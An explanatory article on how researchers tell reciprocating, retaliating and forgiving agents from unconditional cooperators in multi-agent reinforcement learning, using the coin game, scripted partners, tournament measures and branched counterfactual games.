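# Detecting retaliation and unconditional cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

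## The coin game and the dispositions to be told apart

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents learn in a shared environment, so each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. Much of the research concerns social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Agents that pursue only their own reward tend to defect in these games, and researchers have proposed many training methods to get them to cooperate. A popular test is the coin game, in which two players move around a small grid and pick up coloured coins. Papers usually report the score in self-play, where an agent plays against a copy of itself.

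Suppose two agents both earn the full cooperative score in self-play. One is an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever its partner has done. The other is a reciprocator, which cooperates depending on its partner's past cooperation and would retaliate against a defector. Nobody defects in self-play, so the reciprocator never retaliates, and the two agents' records of play look the same however long self-play continues. The difference appears only with another kind of partner, and it matters because a selfish partner can exploit the unconditional cooperator for as long as the game lasts.

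Agents much like these two exist. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy (a rule that gives an agent's action probabilities) on the sum of both players' rewards, which produced an unconditional cooperator. They also built a reciprocator, amTFT, that plays the same policy but keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, amTFT switches to a selfish policy until the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. In self-play on the coin game, the unconditional cooperator averaged 68 points a game and amTFT 63, so ranking by self-play favors the exploitable agent. Against a defector the order reverses, with the unconditional cooperator scoring −56 and amTFT −14.

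### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The strategies that researchers look for in the coin game come from a much simpler one. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs used by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced the LOLA training method, with the player's own payoff first:

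| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises the player's score by 1 point and lowers the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the general conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. The iterated version, in which the same two players meet round after round, also requires 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other does worse than steady cooperation.

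In a single round a selfish player defects. Repetition makes it possible to answer one round's behaviour in the next, and five strategies cover most of what follows. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the partner. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and defects for ever after. The fifth is a tit-for-tat that opens with a defection and copies from then on; game theorists often call it suspicious tit-for-tat. With a memory of one round, each strategy amounts to five entries, one for the opening move and one for each possible previous round (C for cooperate, D for defect):

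| Strategy | Opening | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected | Average per round against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | −1 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | −1 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | −1 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | D | C | D | C | D | −2 |

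Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger agree in the first two columns, and two copies of any of them never leave those columns. The other three entries, which are all that distinguish a reciprocator from an unconditional cooperator, therefore don't affect the score. Lerer and Peysakhovich also observe that in social dilemmas generally, a policy can earn cooperative payoffs by threatening non-cooperation in states that play never reaches. Reward does little to preserve this threat. Always cooperating earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns against a tit-for-tat partner, so an agent that stopped being ready to retaliate would lose no reward in self-play.

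The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. Two copies of suspicious tit-for-tat defect forever and average −2, just like two unconditional defectors, although either would cooperate from the second round on with a partner that kept cooperating. When suspicious tit-for-tat plays ordinary tit-for-tat, the two take turns exploiting each other and average −1.5 each. One accidental defection between two ordinary tit-for-tat players starts the same alternation. Neural-network agents choose their actions with some randomness, so a reciprocator may well score below an unconditional cooperator in self-play because it retaliates against accidental defections.

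In the matrix game, a researcher can at least read the five entries directly from the trained policy. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reported these in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* as probabilities of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs. LOLA agents with policies stored as tables learned probabilities that matched tit-for-tat to two decimal places. In the same game, with payoffs equivalent to those above, neural-network agents trained by a version of the paper's own method, POLA, cooperated with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation and 0.45 after the partner alone had defected. The paper counted a pair of agents as having found tit-for-tat if they earned over 80% of the best possible reward and cooperated with probability below 0.65 after a partner's defection. It calls these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They are also generous, since an agent that cooperates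 after six in ten of its partner's defections could still qualify.

Coin-game agents have no such entries to read. They are neural networks that turn board positions, and often a memory of earlier ones, into steps up, down, left or right, so researchers need behavioural tests.

### Retaliation, forgiveness and the four properties

Zhao and colleagues define reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if the others cooperate. Few trained networks meet this definition, and the 0.45 above falls well short of it despite clearly showing a response to defection. It is more useful to say that an agent reciprocates to the extent that its cooperation depends on its partner's past cooperation.

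Retaliation is a rise in an agent's harmful acts towards a partner, caused by that partner's defection. A rise alone does not establish retaliation, because a partner that chases the agent's coins may leave its own unguarded, and an agent that always takes the nearest coin will then harm it more than before without responding to the defection. Forgiveness is a return to cooperation after retaliation, once the partner cooperates again. Tit-for-tat forgives after a single cooperative round, and grim trigger never does. The amTFT agent resumes cooperation when its punishment phase ends, whatever the partner did in the meantime. If the partner happens to start cooperating during that phase, an observer cannot distinguish the agent's behaviour from forgiveness.

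Lerer and Peysakhovich say an agent should be simple to understand, nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it tries to avoid exploitation) and forgiving (it tries to return to mutual cooperation). The list goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's analysis of tit-for-tat. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar list, but defines a provocable agent as one that retaliates against anti-social behaviour. The difference matters because an agent can avoid exploitation just by reaching its own coins quickly, whereas retaliation is an act aimed at a particular partner. A test that measures only the agent's score checks whether it avoids exploitation and can easily miss whether it retaliates.

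Eccles and colleagues require their reciprocating agents to respond within a single episode (one play of the game from start to finish), because otherwise a learning partner cannot connect the response to its own behavior.

### Rules and payoffs of the coin game

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the coin game as a dilemma in which cooperating takes a series of moves. Two players, usually red and blue, share a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player collects a coin by stepping onto it and gains 1 point whatever its colour, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Collecting a coin of one's own colour (an own-colour pickup) is therefore cooperation, and collecting one of the partner's colour (a mismatched pickup) is defection.

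The payoffs per coin follow from a few assumptions. Half the coins are of each colour. A cooperator goes for every coin of its own colour and no others, while a defector goes for every coin. Only one player collects each coin, and the players are equally quick, so each gets half of the coins that both go for.

- **Two cooperators.** Each collects its own half of the coins and loses nothing, for 0.5 per coin.
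- **Two defectors.** Each wins half of all coins, worth 0.5. A quarter of all coins are of its colour and go to the partner, at −2 apiece, which costs it 0.5. The total is 0.
- **A defector against a cooperator.** The defector gets its own half of the coins unopposed (0.5) and wins half of the cooperator's (0.25), for 0.75. The cooperator keeps the other quarter (0.25) and loses 2 on each coin that the defector takes (0.5), for −0.25.

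These payoffs meet both conditions for an iterated prisoner's dilemma, because 0.75 > 0.5 > 0 > −0.25 and twice 0.5 is more than 0.75 − 0.25. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.25 per coin and lowers its partner's by 0.75, whether the partner cooperates or defects.

Published scores differ from the derived ones, and the difference is informative. The tournament of Lerer and Peysakhovich averaged 1,000 games for each pair of strategies. (The captions of the paper's two tournament tables seem to have changed places; these figures come from the table headed Coins.) Two cooperators with 68 points each must have collected 136 coins between them, which gives a scale for the rest:

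| Player and partner | Derived, per coin | Measured, per game | Measured, divided by 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 0.5 | 68 | 0.50 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Defector with cooperator | 0.75 | 109 | 0.80 |
| Cooperator with defector | −0.25 | −56 | −0.41 |

The assumption that the two agents are equally quick fails. If N coins of each colour appear and the defector takes a share q of the cooperator's, the defector earns N(1 + q) and the cooperator N(1 − 3q). Setting these to 109 and −56 gives N of about 68, which agrees well with the cooperative games, and q of about 0.61. So the defector won roughly three in five contested coins, likely because selfish training teaches an agent to race for coins, whereas a cooperator that has only met cooperators never had to race. The formula also shows that an unconditional cooperator's score turns negative once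 the defector gets more than a third of its coins.

### Variants of the game

The coin game has several versions, and several of the differences between them change what a behavioural test measures. Eccles and colleagues reimplemented it with several coins on the board at once, and Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) used much the same version in *D3C*. Zhao and colleagues shrank the board and shortened the episodes. Other implementations keep two coins on the board, one of each colour, or use boards of 8×8 squares or larger.

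| Feature | Versions | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Coins on the board | One at a time (Lerer and Peysakhovich; Foerster and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues); two; several (Eccles and colleagues; Gemp and colleagues) | With one coin, a player that leaves it must wait for the owner. With more, it may have a coin of its own to fetch, so leaving one is weaker evidence of restraint. |
| Colour of the next coin | Random (Lerer and Peysakhovich; Foerster and colleagues); alternating (Zhao and colleagues) | With alternation, the coin after a mismatched pickup has the offender's colour, so the victim can retaliate at once. With random colours that coin is on average the second to appear. |
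| Board | 3×3 (Zhao and colleagues); 5×5 (Lerer and Peysakhovich; Eccles and colleagues; Gemp and colleagues); 8×8 and larger | Larger boards mean longer walks, fewer pickups per step and fewer ties. |
| Episode length | 50 steps (Zhao and colleagues); 500 steps (Eccles and colleagues; Gemp and colleagues); 500 on average in training (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | A short episode may end before the agent has retaliated, or before it has had time to forgive. |
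| Both players reach a coin together | Both collect it (Zhao and colleagues); they split it; one player wins the tie | The rule changes the payoff of contested coins and the record of who took them. |

Board size and episode length together determine how many coins a player can collect in an episode. On a board with walls, the walk between two randomly chosen squares averages about 1.8 steps at 3×3, 3.2 at 5×5 and a little over 5 at 8×8. In 50 steps, a lone player fetching one coin after another would make about 28 pickups on the smallest of these boards and nine or ten on the largest. Ten pickups give few chances to provoke an agent, observe its response and then check for forgiveness.

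Small boards produce many ties, so the rule for settling them matters. When both players collect a red coin, red gets 1 and loses 2, for a net −1, and blue gets +1. If a coin toss decided who got the coin, they would average −0.5 and +0.5, so the shared rule doubles both payoffs. Zhao and colleagues report that splitting the coin gave very similar results in their experiments. They also found that the original LOLA code settled every tie in favour of the red player, a bug that they say makes the 2017 coin-game results irreproducible. In that code, a red agent would show more mismatched pickups than a blue agent with an identical policy.

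Raw scores from different variants are therefore not comparable, even where the descriptions look alike. Eccles and colleagues give about 50 as the best possible joint return on a 5×5 board over 500 steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich also used a 5×5 board and training games of about 500 steps, but their cooperators earned a joint 136 in tournament games. In their game a new coin appeared with probability 0.1 on each step when the board was empty, which allows at most about 50 coins in 500 steps, so either the tournament games ran much longer than the training games or the coins came faster. A joint score of 50, perfect play for Eccles and colleagues, would be poor play in that tournament. Even within one variant, scores depend on whether a paper counts per game, per coin or per step. Zhao and colleagues give a maximum of one third of a point per step, which equals the familiar 0.5 per coin if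 each coin lasts a step and a half.

### How the agents came to cooperate

The baseline is the naive learner, which improves its own return and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The first player's expected return is V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters. If the first player is a naive learner, it repeatedly moves θ₁ a small step in the direction that raises V₁. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues in 2017, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, very close to the score for mutual defection.

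Some methods change the reward. In D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, each agent gradually learns to mix its partner's reward into its own. An agent trained this way can cooperate without remembering what its partner did, because its partner's losses have become partly its own. Zhao and colleagues chose not to compare their method with others that alter the objective, reasoning that such methods can in principle learn unconditional cooperation. Eccles and colleagues also add to the reward, but they do so to encourage matching. Their imitator receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its own recent record of defections and its partner's.

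LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) changes the learning rule and leaves the reward alone. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive learning step, Δθ₂, and improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own return after that step. Since Δθ₂ depends on how the LOLA agent behaves, the update favours behaviour that steers the partner's learning in ways that raise the LOLA agent's return, which researchers call opponent shaping. Retaliation can raise that return because it makes defection worse for the partner than cooperation, and so teaches the partner to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the same experiments.

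Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA can give very different updates to two networks that behave identically but have different weights. Proximal LOLA (POLA) fixes this by penalising each update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour, whereas LOLA in effect measures the change in the weights. In POLA's ideal form, agents that behave alike before an update still behave alike after it, and the practical approximations come fairly close.

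Best Response Shaping models the end point of the partner's learning instead of a single learning step. It trains the agent against a second network that approximates the best response to the agent's current policy, meaning the policy that would earn a partner the most against that agent. An agent that can be exploited therefore faces a partner that exploits it during training.

M-FOS and Shaper learn to shape their partners without calculating the partner's update. M-FOS, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, sets up a higher-level game in which each move is a whole episode and the reward is that episode's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that steers the partner from one episode to the next. Shaper simplifies this to one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. Both methods reward whatever influence over a learning partner brings the highest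 return, which need not be tit-for-tat.

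## Playing against partners that always cooperate or always defect

Researchers can't tell from an agent's training method alone whether it will retaliate, so they test it against partners whose behaviour they know in advance. The most common partners are two scripts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. An agent that reciprocates should cooperate less with the script that defects, while an unconditional cooperator should cooperate equally with both.

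### Running the test

1. Stop training and fix the agent's weights. If its behaviour still changes during an episode, the cause must be something it has observed or remembered, since it can no longer learn.
2. Write the two scripts. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, give the usual definitions. Always-defect takes the shortest path to the coin whatever its colour. Always-cooperate takes the shortest path to coins of its own colour and never picks up the agent's.
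3. Play many episodes against each script, and as many again in self-play.
4. Record both players' returns, and for every pickup record the coin's colour and who collected it.
5. Play the scripts against themselves and each other on the same board, to find out what an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector score there.

Researchers repeat all this for several seeds (separate training runs that start from different random weights) because the same method can produce quite different agents.

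The definition of always-cooperate doesn't specify what the script does when the only coin on the board belongs to the agent. The script could stand still, wander or move to a good waiting place, and this affects how soon it reaches its own next coin. Always-cooperate partners may therefore differ between papers.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses these two policies to define cooperation and defection. It has language models write Python programs that play the coin game, and counts collecting only coins of one's own colour as cooperation and collecting any coin as defection. Each model can read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Besides playing against a program, researchers can also read the policy in its code, which they can't do with a trained network.

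### Reading the pickup colours

The own-colour rate is the number of own-colour pickups divided by all the agent's pickups. Measuring it against each script gives four combinations:

| Own-colour rate against always-cooperate | Own-colour rate against always-defect | Disposition it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Unconditional cooperator |
| High | Low | Reciprocator |
| Low | Low | Unconditional defector |
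| Low | High | A bully, which exploits cooperators and leaves a defector's coins alone |

The last combination can also result from self-interest. When several coins are on the board and the partner always defects, an agent that collects its own coin gains 1 and may avoid a loss of 2, whereas collecting the partner's coin only gains 1. A purely selfish agent therefore has reason to collect its own coins first, which raises its own-colour rate.

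What counts as a high or low own-colour rate depends on the partner. Against always-cooperate, an unconditional defector gets all the coins of its own colour, because the partner doesn't compete for them, and about half of the partner's, so its own-colour rate is two thirds. Against always-defect, it has to compete for coins of both colours, and the rate is one half. A reader could mistake this drop from 67% to 50% for mild retaliation, even though the agent ignores its partner. Comparing the agent with a scripted defector on the same board avoids this mistake, as does measuring what fraction of the partner's coins that appeared were taken by the agent.

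The tester can also subtract an agent's cooperation rate against always-defect from its rate against always-cooperate to measure how much the partner matters. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a similar round-by-round measure: the probability that an agent cooperates after its opponent cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after its opponent defected. Because each script always makes the same move, the tester has to pool games against both scripts or use a partner that varies its moves to calculate this measure.

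Early coin-game results covered at most one of these two partner types. Foerster and colleagues reported in 2017 that when LOLA agents played each other, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, while naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. The figure was about 60% for LOLA agents that had to infer their partner's policy from its actions. These results show that LOLA agents cooperated with each other more than naive learners did, but not how a LOLA agent would have responded to a defector.

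A low cooperation rate against always-cooperate doesn't prove that an agent is an unconditional defector. Best Response Shaping (BRS) normally includes some self-play during training. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed it, the resulting coin-game agents exploited always-cooperate and did not cooperate with themselves. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained the same way learned suspicious tit-for-tat, whose behaviour depends on its partner in every round but the first. The researchers compare the coin-game agents to extortion strategies, which defect just enough that the partner still does best by cooperating. Such an agent exploits a partner that never retaliates, so a test with constant partners can easily misclassify it as an unconditional defector.

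Constant partners can't reveal forgiveness at all, since always-cooperate never gives the agent anything to forgive and always-defect never goes back to cooperating.

### What POLA and BRS agents scored

In 2022 Zhao and colleagues tested POLA agents on a 3×3 board over 50 steps, first against each other and then against a hard-coded defector that took the shortest path to every coin. They did not use an always-cooperate script. When POLA agents played each other, they had a higher own-colour rate than LOLA agents and scored close to the cooperative maximum of a third of a point per step. Against the defector they scored close to 0, which is what mutual defection earns. The researchers concluded that POLA agents cooperate based on reciprocity.

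That conclusion requires the scores against both partners. Zhao and colleagues found that their LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect. An agent that always defects should also score about 0 against a defector, so only its score against a cooperator distinguishes it from a reciprocator.

The BRS study of 2024 used the same game and the same 50 steps, but added always-cooperate and a search opponent that approximates a best response. Its authors trained new POLA agents from the published code. They used three seeds for BRS and six for POLA, whose behaviour varied more, and averaged 32 games for each pair of agents. The main returns, per step, were:

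| Agent | Against always-defect | In self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cooperator | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| BRS | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 |

The returns against always-defect are easier to judge on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the scripted cooperator's −0.31 count as 0, and let mutual defection, with a return of about 0, count as 1. An agent with return R then has the index

(R + 0.31) / 0.31.

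BRS scores 0.20 / 0.31, or about 0.65, and POLA scores 0.28 / 0.31, or about 0.90. This index, which we calculated from the returns in the BRS paper, measures how far an agent's score has moved from that of an agent that always cooperates towards that of one that always defects. An agent that always defects scores 1, so a high index is not evidence of retaliation unless there is also evidence that the agent cooperates.

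Dividing the self-play return by 0.34 gives a corresponding score for self-play, which is 0.97 for BRS, 0.68 for POLA and about 0 for an unconditional defector. On these numbers, BRS agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other but lose something to a defector, while POLA agents cooperate less well but lose very little to a defector.

Chance should move the average reward for one pair of agents by roughly 0.03, or about 0.1 on the index, since rewards against a defector range from −2 to 1 on most steps and 32 games of 50 steps contain 1,600 steps. Averaging over seeds shrinks this error, and the gap between −0.11 and −0.03 is probably not just luck in the games. Variation between training runs is the bigger concern, because one side of the comparison has only three runs.

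The POLA average combines two kinds of agent. Two of the six seeds exploited always-cooperate and other POLA seeds, and could not cooperate with themselves. The other four did cooperate with themselves, but other POLA seeds exploited them. Four seeds earning 0.34 in self-play and two earning nothing would average 0.23, which matches the published figure. If that is roughly what happened, no seed cooperated at two thirds of the full rate, as the average suggests. This split could also explain why Zhao and colleagues reported self-play scores near the maximum and the later study did not. Results for each seed would have been more informative than the mean in both papers.

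### The same test in LOQA and Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar league on a 3×3 board. The method it introduces, also called LOQA, is a form of opponent shaping that assumes a partner favours the actions it expects to bring the highest returns, and trains the agent to change those expectations. The league included 10 fully trained seeds each of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, and the two scripts. LOQA agents averaged 0.30 in self-play, compared with 0.35 for two scripted cooperators. Against always-defect, LOQA agents averaged −0.05 and POLA again averaged −0.03. With the −0.31 from the BRS study as the zero point, LOQA's index would be about 0.84, and its self-play score is 0.86 of the cooperative one. Using that zero point is reasonable for games this similar, though always-cooperate may wait for its coins differently in the two games.

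The LOQA study also gives a reason to test several checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at different stages of training. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents eventually always cooperated during training and then became less likely to retaliate after a defection, since self-play rewards do little to preserve retaliation. A checkpoint from the middle of training could therefore pass the always-defect test while the final agent fails it, even if their self-play scores are the same.

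In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) followed the LOQA protocol. Their method makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit its partner when past interactions with that partner have gone well for the agent, and less likely when they have gone badly. They report that the trained agents cooperate with themselves and with always-cooperate, avoid exploitation by always-defect, and perform much like LOQA agents. Other researchers have since reported failed attempts to reproduce both methods.

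Duque and colleagues state that a player loses 3 points when its partner takes one of its coins, while the other papers use a loss of 2. With a loss of 3, two equally quick defectors would average 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 per coin instead of 0, and the index would need new end points. The difference may only be an error in the text, so anyone comparing returns across these papers should check the code first.

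### Three tournament measures

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already turned the test into three measures for their tournament. Write S₁(X, Y) for the average return of the first player when it uses strategy X and its partner uses Y, and S₂(X, Y) for the partner's return. C is the cooperative policy and D the defecting one. The measures are:

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), the score in self-play.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), how much worse X does against a defector than a defector would. The more negative it is, the more a defector exploits X.
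- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), how much better X's partner does by always cooperating than by always defecting.

C and D in this tournament were trained networks with fixed weights. This makes the defector a tougher opponent in a race for coins, but also one that another laboratory can't reproduce from a sentence of description. The coin-game results were:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
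|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Safety and the index above contain the same information, since the index equals 1 − Safety(X) / Safety(C). For amTFT, the index is 1 − 16/58, or 0.72, slightly higher than for BRS. The boards and defectors differed too much for this difference to be meaningful.

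Grim is a grim-trigger agent that counts as defection any action by its partner other than the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two trained cooperators rarely take exactly the same route to a coin, so Grim counts harmless detours as defection and starts defecting almost at once. Against the unconditional cooperator, Grim scored 109 and its partner scored −56, exactly the same scores as when an unconditional defector plays that partner. Tests with these two partners therefore cannot distinguish Grim's behaviour in the coin game from unconditional defection, even though its rule is conditional. amTFT avoids this problem by judging its partner's actions by how much the partner gains from them.

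The opposite error is also possible. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested an agent called CCC that cooperates as long as its own accumulated reward stays above a threshold. On an 8×8 coin-game board, CCC kept cooperating with cooperators and avoided being exploited by defectors. In a version of Pong where the scorer gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, CCC had a Safety of −4.6, compared with −18.4 for an unconditional cooperator, and an IncentC of 3.3. Another version changed the partner's loss to 20 points with probability 0.1, which leaves the average loss the same. In games of 1,000 steps, CCC's Safety fell to −12.2 and its IncentC to −5.7, so partners now did better by defecting.

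CCC used the same rule in both games but took longer to detect the defector when losses were rare and large. Losses in the coin game are steadier, but an agent that reacts only after a long record of defections could still look like an unconditional cooperator if a 50-step episode ends before it responds. Plotting its pickups over time in longer episodes would show whether it responds late.

### Telling defence from retaliation

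Aghajohari and colleagues infer retaliation from the returns in their BRS study. They argue that an agent that never retaliates can earn at most about −0.31 against always-defect, so BRS, which earns −0.11, must be retaliating, and POLA, which earns −0.03, must be retaliating more strongly. But −0.31 is the score of one particular cooperator, and a better cooperator could score higher just by reaching its own coins sooner.

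An agent can lose less to a defector, without taking the defector's coins, by waiting at the centre of the board. On a 5×5 board with walls, a new coin appears on average 2.4 steps from the centre, compared with 3.2 steps from a randomly chosen square and 4 from a corner. While the defector fetches a coin of its own colour, an agent that isn't pursuing that coin can walk to the centre and wait. It then reaches more of its own coins before the defector does.

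Some algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose N coins of each colour appear and one player or the other collects every coin. The agent takes m of its partner's coins, and the partner takes n of the agent's. The agent collects N − n coins of its own colour and m of the partner's, and loses 2 points on each of the n coins, so its return is

R = N + m − 3n.

By the same reasoning, the partner's return is R′ = N + n − 3m. Taking one more of the partner's coins raises the agent's return by 1, while saving one more of its own coins raises it by 3. The return against always-defect is therefore three times as sensitive to defence as to retaliation, which makes it a poor measure of retaliation.

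Pickup records give m and n directly. Where a paper reports only returns, the two equations still yield

m = (4N − R − 3R′) / 8,

as long as both players' returns are available. (The formula fails on boards where both players can collect the same coin, including the one that Zhao and colleagues used.) The tournament of Lerer and Peysakhovich reports both returns, and its cooperative games imply an N of about 68. Assuming that N was the same for every pair, the formula gives these estimates:

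| Player | Partner's coins taken, cooperator as partner | Partner's coins taken, defector as partner | Own-colour rate, cooperator as partner | Own-colour rate, defector as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| amTFT | 1 | 24 | 99% | 58% |
| Always defect | 41 | 33 | 62% | 51% |
| Grim | 41 | 33 | 62% | 52% |

amTFT has the high and low rates of a reciprocator, and it took 24 of the defector's coins where it had taken about one of the cooperator's. The two defecting players show the false sign of retaliation described earlier. Their own-colour rates fall when they meet a defector, even though they take fewer of its coins than they took of the cooperator's.

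Against the defector, amTFT scored −14 and the unconditional cooperator scored −56. By these estimates, about 24 points of the 42-point difference came from amTFT taking the defector's coins. The other 18 came from amTFT losing fewer of its own coins, about 35 compared with the cooperator's 41. More than two fifths of amTFT's advantage therefore came from protecting its own coins, even though its designers built it to retaliate.

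To score exactly −14 as well, a pure defender would have had to lose 27 of its 68 coins and take none of the partner's. The defector would then have earned about 95 points, compared with the 32 it earned against amTFT. The agent's own return is the same in both cases, but the partner's return distinguishes them.

In the BRS study, records of individual turns show that BRS agents retaliated after a partner's defection much more often than POLA agents did, even though POLA had the better return against always-defect. Some of POLA's advantage there could come from defence, and some from a general tendency to take coins whether or not the partner has defected.

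IncentC is a better test of retaliation because it compares the partner's returns from cooperating and defecting. Against a pure defender, a partner earns N by cooperating and N + n by defecting, so the defender's IncentC is −n. Better defence brings this closer to 0 but can never make it positive. Cooperation is the partner's better choice only if the agent takes the partner's coins, and takes more of them when the partner defects. amTFT's IncentC of 33 is therefore good evidence of retaliation, and stronger evidence than its Safety of −16. However, IncentC covers only partners that always cooperate or always defect, and a partner that defected occasionally might still have earned more than one that always cooperated.

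## Provoking an agent and watching whether it retaliates and forgives

From the first few steps, a partner that always defects takes the agent's coins, earns more than a cooperator would, gets in the agent's way and lowers the agent's score. If the agent then takes the partner's coins, any of these may have triggered it, and the tester has no earlier period of cooperation to compare with. Because the defection never stops, the tester also can't find out how long the agent would have kept retaliating after a single defection. A more informative partner cooperates for a while, defects at a moment the tester chooses, and then usually cooperates again.

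Economists run much the same experiment on pricing programs. Two learning agents act as sellers, which cooperate by keeping their prices high and defect by undercutting each other. A researcher forces one seller to change its price and watches how the other responds. Several lessons from these experiments apply to the coin game.

### A single pickup, a burst and a longer switch

The mildest provocation is a single mismatched pickup, in which the partner has been collecting only its own coins, takes one of the agent's, and then returns immediately to cooperating. Tit-for-tat retaliates, but a more tolerant agent may not, and a tester who tried only this provocation would mistake that agent for an unconditional cooperator.

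A burst of mismatched pickups can expose the tolerant agent. The tester can start with one coin and lengthen the burst by one coin at a time to see whether the response grows with the burst or appears only past a certain length. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes deviations that last several periods in a market with fluctuating demand. Once the pricing programs detected a deviation, both charged low prices for several periods regardless of demand, then quickly returned to cooperation.

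A longer switch is the best test of forgiveness. The partner might cooperate for 100 steps, defect for 100 and then cooperate for another 100, which gives even a slow agent time to retaliate and then time to stop. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran a very short version on language-model agents in a game where firms choose how much to produce. They injected one betrayal in round 6 and a return to cooperation in round 7, and the agents retaliated and then cooperated again. However, the cooperative prompt printed for the paper's other game includes an instruction to punish an opponent that exploits the agent. If the agents in the production game had similar instructions, the test mostly measured how well they followed them.

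The tester must again keep the agent's weights fixed, because repeating a provocation on an agent that is still learning would test a slightly different agent each time. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024), a learning agent at first forgave its partner repeatedly, but each round of punishment made it less inclined to cooperate, until cooperation collapsed.

### Branching one game into several copies

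An agent that takes its partner's coin after a provocation might have taken it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) gives a clear example from a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which simple learning agents switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. They had no memory of past play, so none of those defections could have been retaliation. The way around this is to compare each provoked game with a copy of the same game in which the provocation doesn't happen:

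1. Let the agent play with a cooperative script until the partner is standing next to one of the agent's coins.
2. Save everything that affects later play, including the board, the agent's memory, the script's internal state and the random-number generator.
3. Restart from the saved moment. In the provoked branch the partner takes the coin, and in the quiet branch it steps elsewhere.
4. From the next step on, run the same cooperative script in both branches.
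5. Count the agent's mismatched pickups in each branch and subtract. Repeat this from many saved moments.

The branches diverge even if they start with the same random numbers. In the quiet branch, the coin stays on the board until its owner fetches it, so the next coin appears later. Preparing a list of coins in advance removes most of this difference, because the tenth coin, for example, then has the same colour and square in both branches. The players' positions still differ for a while, and only tests that hold the board fixed and change what the agent remembers remove that difference.

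In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for pricing programs. He forces one seller to deviate for one period and compares its profit with what it would have earned without deviating. In 36% of the deviations he tested, the other seller's punishment made the deviation unprofitable.

Comparison with an undisturbed branch doesn't show whether the agent is responding to the defection or just to being disturbed. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents and then froze them. When they forced one agent to undercut for a single period, the other agent's price fell in 1,013 pairs. Both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. This resembles retaliation followed by forgiveness, but the other agent's price also fell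 in 960 pairs, and then recovered in the same way, when they forced the first agent to raise its price, which is a cooperative move.

The researchers also worked out where play would go from every possible starting point. In 914 pairs it always ended up in the same pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. They acknowledge that a punishment rule may legitimately react to any departure from the usual prices. But if an agent responds the same way to a generous move as to a hostile one, its response isn't retaliation as defined here, because the partner's defection doesn't cause it.

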